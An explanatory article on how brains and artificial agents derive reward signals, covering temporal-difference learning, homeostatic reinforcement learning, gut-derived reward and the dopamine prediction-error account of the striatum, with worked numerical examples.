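# Internal reward signals: how brains and artificial agents derive reward from their own sensory input

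## What is a reward signal, and who supplies it?

A reward signal is a number that a learning system uses to adjust its future behaviour. A high number makes the system more likely to repeat what it just did, and a low number makes it less likely. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error. Neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe how animals learn from food, drink and pain. In most artificial systems a person writes the rule that produces the number, but an animal's brain has to produce it using only its sensations. An internal reward is a reward signal that an agent computes for itself, from its senses, its bodily state or its model of the world.

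A small robot in a maze illustrates the other basic terms. Its *state* is its situation, which might be just its position. Its *actions* are the moves available to it, and its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state ("at this junction, turn left"). The *reward function* turns each situation, or each change of situation, into a reward signal. A common choice for mazes is −1 for every step until the robot gets out. Since the robot learns to maximise its total reward, this reward function favours short routes. The *value function* is a learned estimate of the total reward still to come from a state, so a junction four steps from the exit has a value of −4 if the robot takes the shortest route.

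Reward and value can differ. An hour at the dentist has a low reward but may have a high value because of what comes after it.

### Learning from prediction errors

The usual way to build a value function from experience is temporal-difference learning. Each time the agent passes from one situation to the next, it computes a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the earlier situation and s′ the next one, r is the reward that arrives on the way, and V(s) and V(s′) are the agent's current estimates of value. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The error δ is therefore the reward received plus the value now expected, minus the value expected before. The agent then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new evidence:

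V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate α sets how big a part.

Suppose a monkey hears a tone and then gets a drop of juice (r = 1), with no reward after that. V(s′) is then zero, so γ has no effect. Let α be 0.5, and suppose the monkey starts with no expectations.

| Trial | Value of the tone before the juice | Prediction error | Value of the tone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
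| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The juice is the same every time, but the error halves on each trial as the tone comes to predict the juice. If the experimenter now withholds the juice, the error is 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, and the tone's value halves on that trial and on every later trial without juice.

Psychologists call the juice a *primary reward*, because an innate mechanism makes it reinforcing. The tone becomes a *secondary reward*, which reinforces behaviour only because experience has linked it to a primary one. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) equates the signal r with primary reward and a rise in predicted value with secondary reward. Suppose a light comes on before the trained tone. When the tone follows, r = 0 because there is no juice yet, but predicted value rises from 0 for the light to 0.875 for the tone. With γ = 1 the error is 0.875, and the light's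 value climbs to about 0.44 before the monkey tastes any juice on that trial.

### The reward paradox

The juice example has a gap, because its writer supplied the 1. A real monkey gets a sweet liquid on its tongue without any number attached.

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?* (2019), call this gap the "reward paradox". In the standard scheme, an agent receives observations of the world through one channel and reward through another. An artificial agent that learns to play Ms. Pac-Man receives each change in the score directly through the reward channel. A human player has no such channel and only sees the screen. Animals in the wild don't seem to have one either. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace arrive through the ordinary senses, along with everything else, and the animal has to infer which of its sensations are good. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement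 Learning* (2025) approaches the same gap from physiology. In standard theory, the model's designer decides which resources are worth seeking. Theories of bodily regulation describe how an organism should act on its needs, but they mostly don't explain how it learns what it could eat to meet them.

An obvious answer is that evolution produced the reward function. Juechems and Summerfield accept part of this. The brain clearly has dedicated mechanisms for needs such as hunger and fatigue, and the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, signals those needs to the neurons that respond to reward. Some modellers go further and call the brain's dopamine neurons a "reward retina", as if these cells sensed reward in the world the way an eye senses light.

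An object's reward value depends on the person's state and attitudes as well as on the object. A hamburger is more rewarding to a hungry person, less so to someone nervous before an exam, and even less so to a committed vegetarian. A modeller can account for hunger by treating the body as part of the environment, so that being hungry is a fact about the world, like the presence of the hamburger. Juechems and Summerfield think this approach becomes hard to defend for moods and moral attitudes, which are private mental phenomena. They propose that animals compute reward as progress towards desired internal states.

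How serious the paradox is depends on how "environment" is defined. If it means the world outside the body, it excludes moods, and standard theory misdescribes animals. But it can also mean everything outside the learning mechanism, which would include moods.

### A critic inside the animal

Barto takes the wider reading. On his account, a reinforcement learning agent is not a whole animal or robot. It is the component inside the animal or robot that learns from reward, and its environment includes the rest of the body and the rest of the brain. The textbook diagram places a "critic" in the environment, meaning a mechanism that maps states to reward signals, and Barto locates this critic in the animal's own nervous system. (Engineers also use the name "adaptive critic" for a learned value function. That one sits inside the learner and predicts what the first critic will deliver.)

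In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis, Barto and colleagues split the environment in the usual reinforcement learning diagram into an external part, which is the world, and an internal part, which contains the critic. The learner makes decisions, such as to move in a certain way, and the muscles turn these into actions on the world. The critic then sends the learner a reward *signal*. On this view, all of an animal's reward signals come from inside the animal. Singh and colleagues distinguish these signals from "rewards" in the everyday sense, which are objects or events, such as a drop of juice, that bring an animal back for more.

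Reinforcement learning theorists draw the boundary between a learner and its environment according to what the learner can control. They treat the computation of reward as external to the learner, even when it happens in the same brain and the learner knows exactly how it works, because a learner that could set its own reward signal at will would have no task left.

This answer removes the apparent contradiction, because the dedicated reward channel runs between two parts of one brain. But Barto acknowledges that it does not explain how the critic turns a taste into a number. A well-posed reinforcement learning problem needs some bounded function from states to reward signals, and the theory applies whatever generates them. Barto counts this as an advantage, since the same algorithms can then serve many purposes, but it leaves open why juice should be worth 1 to a monkey.

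The redrawn diagram also keeps an assumption that not everyone accepts, that the critic delivers a single number. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that animals pursue several goals at once and that no one signal could combine them. Pain calls for a response now, while hunger can wait for hours or days. They add that some of the best compromises between goals never score highest under any fixed weighted sum, and that a strict order of priority (safety first, and food only to break ties) cannot be faithfully expressed as one number. The argument from timing looks like the weakest of these, because a critic with access to the state of the body could change its weights from moment to moment. The argument from strict priorities is harder to answer, at least where the quantities vary continuously.

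### Where the number, the rule and the standard come from

Calling a reward "internal" conveys little if every reward signal in an animal is internal. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, find a similar problem with "extrinsic" and "intrinsic". Psychologists call motivation extrinsic when, for example, someone works for a prize, and intrinsic when a child plays for the sake of playing. The difference isn't whether the reward comes from outside or inside the agent, since even the reward from food depends on both an object in the world and how full the animal is. Intrinsic reward is also different from secondary reward, because children explore very soon after birth, before exploration could have led to food often enough for them to learn the link. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more technical definition, in which a reward is intrinsic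 if the agent's own observations over its lifetime are enough to compute it, without access to hidden facts about the environment.

It helps to ask separately where a reward signal is computed, where the rule for computing it comes from, and where the standard that the rule applies comes from. The rule is the procedure, such as "compare the present state with the target and reward any improvement", and the standard in this example is the target.

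| Reward signal | Where the computation happens | Source of the rule | Source of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-game score | In the game, outside the agent | The researcher, who chose to use changes in score as reward | The game's programmers, who decided what earns points |
| Relief of hunger | In the animal's body and brain | Evolution | Mostly evolution, through the energy level that the body maintains |
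| Match with a remembered song | In the bird's brain | Probably evolution | The adult bird that it heard when young |
| Artificial curiosity | Inside the artificial agent | The designer | The agent's own earlier prediction errors |

In the video game, all three answers are outside the agent. A person playing the same game may well enjoy watching the score go up, but her own brain is then turning digits on a screen into a reward, so her case would belong in a separate row of the table.

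In the case of hunger, an animal computes reward internally, but it inherits the rule and most of the standard from its ancestors. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) compares the engineer, who provides the reward function in AI research, to evolution across generations, which is ultimately the source of motivation in biology. The paper favors accounts in which reward derives from the organism's need to keep its vital variables within safe bounds, because these tie reward to something physiologists can measure. The animal's hunger and what it has learned about food vary within its lifetime.

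*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a young songbird memorises its tutor's song and then judges its own practice against that memory. Evolution presumably supplied the disposition to memorise and compare, but the standard has to come from experience, because evolution could not have supplied the song of a particular neighbour. The paper calls this a secondary reward because it uses that term for every reward that the genes do not encode. On the narrower definition, a secondary reward gets its power from its link to a primary one. The song doesn't clearly fit that definition, because the bird learned the standard but nothing in the account requires a good match ever to have led to a primary reward such as food.

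An agent can compute its own reward and still depend on its designer for the rule, as artificial curiosity shows. In the early 1990s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving an agent a component that predicts what will happen next, and rewarding the agent whenever that component improves. If its error on some part of the world falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the reward might be 0.3. If the error stays at 0.8, or at zero, there is no reward. Nobody outside the agent has to score its behaviour, and the standard shifts as the agent learns. But Schmidhuber wrote the rule, and a small change to it would produce a different agent. Barto and colleagues stress that the reward is for getting better at prediction, not for being right. An agent rewarded for being right could do very well by staying with what it can already predict. Juechems and Summerfield observed in 2019 that most such systems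 used these signals to supplement an external reward, and that this only partly answered the question of where rewards come from.

A designer can also use a search to find a reward function instead of choosing one by hand. Singh and colleagues search through many possible reward functions and keep the one whose learners do best, over simulated lifetimes, on a separate measure of fitness. A person still writes this measure, the *outer objective*, and chooses which reward functions the search may consider.

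### From reward to what an agent pursues

The origin of a reward function matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because the reward function strongly shapes what an agent learns to do. If a programmer rewards a chess program for capturing pieces, it may learn to capture pieces and lose games. Mineault and colleagues suggest that if neuroscientists could work out the human brain's reward functions, engineers might build the useful ones into AI systems and leave out those behind aggression or the pursuit of power. They admit that this would be a large job, because the brain's rewards have many interacting components, most of which weaken as the animal gets its fill, and the rewards change over a lifetime.

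This kind of influence does not guarantee that the agent will pursue the reward itself. The temporal-difference rule uses r to update the estimates, but the agent chooses actions without r, from estimates or habits it has already formed. If learning is switched off after training, the agent keeps acting with no reward signal. An animal trained with the tone and the juice might come to seek the juice, the tone, or the corner of the room where both occur, and its behaviour will look the same as long as the three occur together.

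Evolution shows that the criterion that shapes a creature can differ from the goals the creature ends up with. Vamplew and colleagues point out that natural selection favours reproduction, but organisms need not store reproduction as a goal. They seek food, sex and company, and offspring tend to result. The parallel with machine learning is loose, since evolution selects among genomes over many generations, while a reward signal adjusts a single agent as it learns. How often trained AI agents end up with goals that differ from the criterion that shaped them is an empirical question that biology cannot settle.

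## How can bodily needs be turned into a reward?

An old explanation of reward, at least for food and drink, starts from the body's need to keep its water, glucose and temperature close to certain levels. On this view, juice is worth 1 to a monkey because it moves the body's water back towards its level. The psychologist Clark Hull built a theory of motivation on this idea in the 1940s. A *drive* here is a number that measures how far the body is from its desired levels. In Hull's theory, whatever lowers a drive reinforces the behaviour that came before it. The theory dominated the psychology of motivation into the 1950s and then lost ground. It could not explain why a light that predicts food becomes attractive even though it fills no need, or why animals eat and drink before they are short of anything.

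Keramati and Gutkin (2014) combined drive reduction with reinforcement learning in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They kept the usual learning rules but calculated reward from the reduction in drive, whereas modellers normally set it by hand.

### Reward as a fall in drive

Let h be an animal's water deficit, the gap between the desired level and the present one. A simple drive function is D(h) = h², which is zero when the animal has exactly enough water and grows faster and faster as the gap widens. The reward for any event is the fall in drive that it causes:

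r = D(h_t) − D(h_{t+1})

Suppose the deficit is 0.8 and every drink cuts it by 0.3.

| Drink | Deficit before | Deficit after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.01 | 0.16 | −0.15 |

The drinks are identical, but their reward shrinks as the animal drinks and becomes a punishment once it has too much water. These numbers can be used directly as r in the temporal-difference rule. A light that predicts the drink then acquires value like any other predictor of reward, which removes one of the old objections to Hull.

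Earlier models multiplied the size of a drink by the animal's thirst, so a bigger drink always gave more reward. In this model, a slightly thirsty animal (deficit 0.2) gets a reward of 0.04 from a drink of 0.2, nothing from one of 0.4, and −0.12 from one of 0.6. Keramati and Gutkin suggest testing the two kinds of model by offering such an animal larger and larger drinks.

The total reward is also limited. The first two drinks bring 0.39 + 0.21 = 0.60, which is the starting drive minus the final drive (0.64 − 0.04). The intermediate drive values cancel, however many drinks there are. Since drive cannot fall below zero, an animal that starts with a deficit of 0.8 can never collect more than 0.64 in total, whereas a game score can rise without limit. The animal can't gain by making itself thirsty either, because going from no deficit to 0.8 gives a reward of −0.64, and drinking back to no deficit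 gives +0.64.

### Seeking reward and staying stable

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent with this reward, if it discounts the future, does best by keeping its drive low. For paths that end at the desired level, with a discount factor γ below 1:

total discounted reward = D(h₀) − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

The agent can't change its starting drive D(h₀), and 1 − γ is positive, so the policy that collects the most reward also keeps discounted drive lowest. The example below compares two routes that start with the same thirst and end in the same state, with discounted totals for γ = 0.9.

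| Route | Deficit at each step | Undiscounted reward | Discounted reward | Discounted drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.8 → 0.2 → 0 → 0 | 0.64 | 0.636 | 0.040 |
| Detour | 0.8 → 1.0 → 0.2 → 0 | 0.64 | 0.536 | 1.036 |

Without discounting, the detour through worse thirst is as good as the direct route, because later relief fully offsets the earlier loss. Discounting makes the later relief count for less, so it no longer makes up for that loss. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future reward to keep their bodies stable, and they offer this as a reason why animals discount at all.

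That conclusion seems too strong, because discounting is only necessary if reward is a *change* in drive, as they define it. An agent that received −D at every step, as a penalty for being in need, would prefer the direct route even without discounting (−0.04 against −1.04). The same algebra shows why the theorem holds. The reward D(h_t) − D(h_{t+1}) equals [D(h_t) − γD(h_{t+1})] − (1 − γ)D(h_{t+1}). The bracketed part has a discounted sum of D(h₀) on every route that ends at the desired level, so only the remaining part, a small penalty for being in need, can favour one route over another. The 2025 review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* notes a related connection to reward shaping, in which engineers add bonuses for progress to help an agent learn faster.

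The theorem also assumes that the agent observes its internal state exactly, that the desired level stays fixed, and that the agent is right on average about what a drink will do to its body. It concerns discounted drive. At γ = 0.5, a crisis ten steps away has about a thousandth of the weight of one now, so an agent could satisfy the theorem and still die in a later crisis that it should have prepared for.

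An agent that learns by trial and error might have to try fatal states to find out that they are bad. Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that started 30 units from the desired level and moved one unit at a time. Across 100,000 agents and 1,500 trials, none strayed further than 61 units. A long run of steps in the wrong direction is unlikely by chance, and every step back gives the agent a chance to learn from the punishment it has already had. This protection depends on small steps, so it would not help an animal that could poison itself with one mouthful.

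### Acting before the need arises

An agent that maximises future reward has reason to act before a deficit appears. Keramati and Gutkin model a 1980 experiment in which Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats a distinctive cue, then injected them with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature was clear on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. In the simulation, the agent learns to warm up at the cue because this reduces its total deviation from normal temperature.

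Physiologists often explain such behaviour by *allostasis*, the idea that the body changes its target in anticipation of a demand. According to the review, a moving target can be added to the model, but an agent with a fixed target may look the same from outside because it plans over time. In fever, for example, the best route to health goes through a larger deviation from the target. One way to tell the theories apart is to test what an animal can learn. On Keramati and Gutkin's reading, allostatic theory allows only anticipatory reflexes, such as shivering before the cold arrives, while their model also predicts that an animal could learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals that cold is coming.

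### Several needs at once

With more than one need, the model raises each gap to a power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root, where n is greater than m and m is greater than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for thirst and hunger is

D = √(thirst⁴ + hunger⁴)

which is the earlier h² when one of them is zero. In the table, each drink cuts thirst by 0.3 and each meal cuts hunger by 0.3.

| Thirst | Hunger | Offer | Reward |
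|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | One drink | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | One drink | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | One drink | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | One meal | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Two drinks | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | One drink and one meal | 0.55 |

An animal that is thirstier than it is hungry gets far more reward from water than from food. If it is equally short of both, it prefers a mixture, because meeting each need brings diminishing returns. Juechems and Summerfield cite an early conditioning experiment consistent with this, in which a cue linked to both food and water became more valuable than a cue linked to only one. Hunger also lowers the value of a drink, from 0.39 to 0.22 in the table. Keramati and Gutkin compare this with findings that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

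This partly answers the objection by Vamplew and colleagues that one number cannot serve several goals, because the agent still receives a single reward signal but the weight of each need changes with the state of the body. Some modellers have nonetheless dropped the single number. In an example from the review, Dulberg and colleagues (2023) gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete over what to do next. These modular agents coped better in complex environments.

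The shape of the drive function also determines how the agent treats risk. From a deficit of 0.8, a certain drink of 0.3 brings a reward of 0.39, while a coin toss between a drink of 0.6 and nothing brings 0.30 on average, so the agent chooses the certain drink. Animals sometimes do the opposite. Juechems and Summerfield mention birds that forage riskily at dusk to store enough energy for a cold night, and they think the homeostatic model fits this well, but the squared drive doesn't. Suppose a bird also starts at 0.8 and can only survive the night with a deficit of 0.2 or less. The certain meal leaves it at 0.5, so it dies, while the gamble gives it an even chance of surviving. A modeller would have to add a penalty for dying, or derive the drive from the probability of survival.

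Engineers face a similar choice when they build needs into machines. In simulations the review describes, agents learned to move their whole bodies because they had to reach food, with no separate reward for movement. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes setting an acceptable range for quantities such as a machine's energy and heat, and subtracting a penalty from the ordinary task reward when a quantity leaves its range. He suggests that this may keep task success from making up for damage to the machine. Subtraction alone can't guarantee that, because a machine that overheats to earn a task reward of 0.6 and receives a penalty of 0.5 still gains 0.1.

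### Taste now, water later

Water takes about ten minutes to reach the blood in significant amounts, but an animal has to decide at once whether to keep drinking. Keramati and Gutkin therefore let the agent compute reward from an estimate, based on taste and texture, of how the drink will change its body. The body itself changes by the actual amount, which can differ from the estimate.

An experiment by McFarland (1969) supports this. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. McFarland then disconnected the green key and added a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and through a tube into the stomach in the other. The animals that could taste the water soon switched to the yellow key, and pecked more slowly as their thirst passed. The other group never adopted the yellow key. Water in the stomach still quenched thirst, since when the animals stopped depended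 only on the total delivered by both routes. In the model, water that bypasses the mouth has an estimated benefit of zero, so this water satisfies the animal without reinforcing the peck.

In *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025) argue that the primary reward of food and drink comes from subliminal signals that arise after swallowing, during digestion. They treat taste and other early signals as secondary or "proxy" rewards, which help an animal learn and plan but do not keep a behaviour going by themselves.

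Brain recordings show that such late signals exist. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022) deprived mice of water overnight, then let them drink for five minutes while recording dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a region of the midbrain. About 22% of the neurons responded in time with licking. A second wave of activity, in 39% of the neurons, began about ten minutes after the first lick, when the bottle was gone and the water was entering the blood. Salty water, which dehydrates, produced the response to licking but not the delayed wave. The mice learned to prefer whichever of two fluids rehydrated them better, unless the researchers silenced these dopamine neurons after the mice had drunk.

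*A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors* (Grove, Hakimi and colleagues, 2025, preprint) tested the same idea with sugar. Mice could lick two flavoured drinks. Licking one triggered an infusion of glucose straight into the stomach, and licking the other triggered an infusion of the same volume of water. Over six days of training, the mice's preference for the flavour paired with glucose rose from 35% to 81%. In mice whose dopamine neurons were silenced during training, the preference barely changed (48% to 53%). Because the glucose bypassed the tongue, its taste can't explain the increase.

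The mouth still plays a part in this learning. In pilot tests by the same team, glucose in the stomach had no effect on preference if it arrived at a different time from the flavour. When the team stimulated dopamine release in the part of the amygdala that responds to nutrients, mice came to prefer the flavour they were tasting, but they would not work for the stimulation alone. The preprint also cites earlier findings that mice learn to lick a flavour for a stomach infusion but not to press a lever for one. However, *Learning of food preferences*, a review of the field, includes lever pressing among the responses that stomach infusions have reinforced in mice.

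*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* defends the older view that taste and flavour are primary rewards. Very young rat pups react differently to different tastes, in some cases before they could have learned what follows. Part of this dispute is about the word "primary". Sweetness qualifies if a primary reward is an innate one, but gut signals fit better if it is whatever keeps a food valuable in the long run, because infusions into the stomach can turn an innate dislike of bitter or sour flavours into a strong and lasting preference. Homeostatic models can accommodate both kinds of reward. The 2025 review describes versions in which the mouth's estimate of a food's effects may start out innate and then improve through error correction, as the body senses the actual effects.

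If that correction fails, the agent eats too much. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a fixed bonus T to the reward for every mouthful, whatever the body needs. With a squared drive and mouthfuls of size k, the agent settles T/(2k) above its desired level. If k = 0.3 and T = 0.06, it overshoots by 0.1. The bonus also removes the ceiling on total reward, since every mouthful adds another T. Sung and Small (2025), in *In defense of pleasure*, doubt that pleasure drives obesity. They blame unhealthy diets for dulling the internal signals, which in the model would be a fault in the correction rather than a bonus for taste.

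### Goals as desired levels

Keramati and Gutkin restricted their theory to rewards that have a regulatory system in the body, and left social contact and novelty for future work. Juechems and Summerfield extend the idea much further, proposing that people also have desired levels of financial stability or moral worth, and that reward is again the reduction in distance to those levels. For example, a school student picks the goal of becoming a lawyer, then judges each choice, such as whether to study or see friends, by whether it brings her closer to that goal. She therefore doesn't have to compare an impossibly large number of possible futures.

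Some suggestive evidence comes from New York taxi drivers, who tended to go home after earning a fixed amount, even on busy days when another hour would have paid especially well. This looks more like meeting a target than maximising income. But Juechems and Summerfield admit that getting richer doesn't always reduce the wish for more money, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which rewards shrink near the target.

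Their own experiment shows that people can keep track of two quantities and even them out, but not whether they would want to without being paid. Participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of, so two lions and six elephants counted as two. Their choices depended about equally on the current imbalance and on the number of animals on offer, as the model predicts. But the payment rule made balance profitable, so anyone trying to earn money would have corrected the imbalance.

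A deeper difficulty is explaining where the new levels come from. Evolution can explain the desired concentration of the blood, but not the wish to be a lawyer. Saying that the student chose that goal because it would be rewarding is circular, since the goal is supposed to define the reward. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that more complex goals may arise as means of meeting simple needs, and that friends and advertising supply others. But they admit that they do not know how people arrive at their goals, and they suspect that the process is partly arbitrary.

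The means-to-an-end suggestion works best for goals that the theory is least needed to explain. If savings matter because they buy food, they are an ordinary secondary reward, and learned value explains their appeal without any desired level of wealth. A separate level would only be necessary for goals that still motivate someone after the link to food or safety has gone, and means-end reasoning doesn't determine what that level should be. Artificial agents don't help identify it. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, a 2025 paper on such agents, ties the desired levels to what an agent needs to stay viable, but in a simulation the designer decides what viability requires.

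Social contact may be an intermediate case. The review cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues that traced a hypothalamic circuit that regulates it, so researchers may be able to measure this need much as they measure thirst. Nothing comparable exists for moral worth. A physiologist can find the salt level that the blood returns to without watching what the animal chooses, but a modeller who infers a person's desired moral worth from her choices can fit almost any behaviour by setting the level afterwards. A fair test would fix the target in advance, for instance by asking taxi drivers each morning how much they mean to earn and then recording when they stop.

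## How do dopamine and the striatum learn from reward?

After one process in the brain has turned juice into a number, another has to use that number to change behaviour. In mammals, much of this learning happens in the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex that helps select actions. Midbrain neurons release the chemical dopamine into it. According to the most widely held account, brief rises and falls in dopamine carry the prediction error δ of temporal-difference learning, and the striatum adjusts its connections accordingly.

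### From cortex to action and back

The cortex and the thalamus, a relay for sensory and movement signals, send excitatory connections to the striatum. Most striatal neurons are inhibitory and belong to one of two classes, named after the dopamine receptors they carry. D1 neurons inhibit part of the substantia nigra, a midbrain region that itself inhibits the brain's movement centres, so a movement becomes more likely when D1 neurons fire. D2 neurons act through a longer route and are traditionally thought to suppress actions, but the two classes' roles may be less distinct. *Computational Framework Explains How Animals Select Actions with Rewarding Outcomes* (Weaver, 2015) describes a model by Gurney, Humphries and Redgrave in which D1 and D2 neurons for the same action cooperate to select it.

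Dopamine neurons complete the loop. Those in another part of the substantia nigra mainly supply the upper (dorsal) striatum, while those in the neighbouring ventral tegmental area mainly supply the lower (ventral) striatum.

*Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (Bech, Crochet and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the circuit with a simple task. A thirsty mouse gets water if it licks a spout within a second of a flick to one whisker. In the first 20–50 milliseconds after the flick, D1 neurons responded more strongly in trained mice than in untrained mice. Researchers then used optogenetics, in which light activates neurons that carry a light-sensitive protein. A brief pulse of light to the D1 neurons made trained mice lick without a whisker flick, but a pulse to the D2 neurons did not.

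### The three-factor rule

By the time the water arrives, the mouse has felt the flick, but it has also heard noises and shifted its feet. The brain has to strengthen the connection that led to the lick and leave the others alone. A three-factor rule does this by making the change depend on activity in the sending neuron, activity in the receiving neuron, and dopamine:

change in connection strength = α × e × δ

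Here α is a learning rate and δ is the dopamine signal relative to its usual level. The eligibility trace e is a temporary mark that a connection acquires when its two neurons are active together. If α is 0.1 and δ is 0.5, a connection with a fresh trace (e = 1) gains 0.05, one whose trace has faded to 0.4 gains 0.02, and one that was inactive gains nothing. If the water was fully expected, δ is zero and no connection changes.

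Haruo Kasai's group worked out much of the chemistry in slices of brain tissue. When the two neurons fire together, calcium enters the receiving cell and activates an enzyme that strengthens the connection. A second enzyme normally shuts the first one down. In D1 neurons, dopamine disables this second enzyme, so the connection can strengthen. Dopamine still had this effect when it arrived up to a second after the neurons fired together.

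A one-second window, though long enough to link a lick to a drop of water, is far too short for the wave of dopamine that Grove, Gray and colleagues recorded about ten minutes after mice began to drink. Learning from that wave presumably relies on some longer-lasting memory of the drink.

The single equation above is a simplification, because D2 neurons learn from falls in dopamine. D2 receptors bind dopamine about a hundred times more tightly than D1 receptors do, so they are probably mostly occupied at ordinary dopamine levels and can respond to a drop. Kasai's group trained mice to distinguish a tone that predicted reward from a distracting tone. When the distracting tone brought no reward, dopamine dipped in the ventral striatum, and this dip helped strengthen connections onto D2 neurons.

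*Computational Characteristics of the Striatal Dopamine System Described by Reinforcement Learning* (Fujita, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020) models this division. Positive errors train one set of connections, negative errors train another, and the model estimates value by subtracting the negative total from the positive one. Suppose a mouse has learned that one tone is worth 0.8 and treats a similar tone the same way. When the similar tone brings no reward, its negative total can grow to 0.8 and cancel its value without erasing what the mouse learned about the original tone. When Fujita and colleagues disabled learning from negative errors and added noise to the fixed connections that encode the agent's position, the model came to assign unwarranted values to some places.

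### Dopamine as a prediction error

The evidence that dopamine carries δ first came from recordings in monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) matched the firing of midbrain dopamine neurons to the errors of temporal-difference learning. The table compares these errors with the neurons' responses in a fully trained animal, with juice worth 1 and no discounting.

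| Situation | δ at the cue | Firing at the cue | δ at the usual time of juice | Firing at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice with no cue | – | – | 1 | Burst |
| Cue, then juice | 1 | Burst | 0 | No change |
| Cue, then no juice | 1 | Burst | −1 | Drop below baseline |

The third row shows most clearly that the firing depends on expectation. Firing drops when the juice fails to arrive, even though nothing happens in the outside world at that moment, so the expectation must include when the juice was due.

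Naoshige Uchida's laboratory later found the same pattern in mice, using light to confirm that the recorded cells were dopamine neurons. It also found neighbouring inhibitory neurons whose firing followed the expected reward and hardly changed when the reward was delivered or omitted. The researchers manipulated these inhibitory neurons and showed that their activity is subtracted from dopamine firing, much as the formula subtracts V(s). Mice will also press a lever to have their dopamine neurons stimulated, and some continue even when each press brings a shock to the feet.

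Dopamine doesn't fit the prediction-error account perfectly. In mice, the response to a fully predicted reward usually shrinks but doesn't disappear. Bech and colleagues suggest that mice may be worse at timing than monkeys, or less thoroughly trained. Dopamine signals also differ between regions of the striatum, and not all of them signal reward. Prediction errors are clearest in the ventral striatum, while movement-related signals are more prominent in the dorsal striatum. In the tail (rear end) of the striatum, loud unexpected sounds raise dopamine but rewards do not, and stimulating dopamine fibres there makes mice avoid whatever they were doing.

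### Where does r enter?

The formula requires the reward, r, as well as the two values. Dopamine neurons receive inputs from many regions, including the cortex, the amygdala, the hypothalamus and several parts of the brainstem. The hypothalamus signals bodily needs, so it is an obvious route for primary reward.

Signals about bad outcomes may reach dopamine neurons through the lateral habenula, a small structure that reduces their firing by exciting inhibitory neurons in the midbrain. In *Learning shapes the aversion and reward responses of lateral habenula neurons*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2017) found that bitter tastes, pain and attacks by other mice excited lateral habenula neurons, while sugar inhibited them. A cue for something unpleasant began to excite these neurons after a few trials, but a cue for sugar inhibited them only after prolonged training.

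O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues, in *PVLV*, turned part of this anatomy into a model. The name stands for "primary value, learned value". Temporal-difference learning uses one error for everything, but this model gives primary rewards and learned cues separate pathways:

1. When juice arrives, the lateral hypothalamus excites the dopamine neurons. The strength of this signal, PVe, is the built-in value of the reward, so it corresponds to r.
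2. The ventral striatum learns when to expect the juice and sends an inhibitory signal, PVi, at that time. The error for primary reward is PVe − PVi, and this error trains PVi.
3. The central amygdala learns which cues go with juice. Its signal, LVe, excites the dopamine neurons as soon as the cue appears. It moves towards PVe, but only while a primary reward is present or expected.
4. A slower inhibitory signal, LVi, gradually reduces the response to very familiar cues, so the error for cues is LVe − LVi.
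5. The dopamine neurons use the primary error whenever a primary reward is present or expected, and the cue error at other times.

The restriction in step 3 matters because there is no juice yet when the tone starts. If the amygdala learned at that moment, it would learn that the tone is worth nothing. Suppose the tone lasts until the juice arrives, juice is worth 1, and both learned signals close half of the remaining gap on each trial. Leaving out the slow LVi gives:

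| Trial | Dopamine at the tone | Dopamine at the time of juice |
|---|---|---|
| 1: juice | 0 | 1 |
| 2: juice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3: juice | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4: no juice | 0.875 | −0.875 |

The response to the tone grows while the response to the juice shrinks, but these changes happen in different parts of the brain, so one can occur without the other. This gives PVLV an advantage over simple temporal-difference models. In *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine*, which updates PVLV, Mollick, Hazy and colleagues (2020) cite recordings with delays of more than about four seconds between cue and reward. The neurons developed a substantial response to the cue but lost very little of their response to the reward, even after long training.

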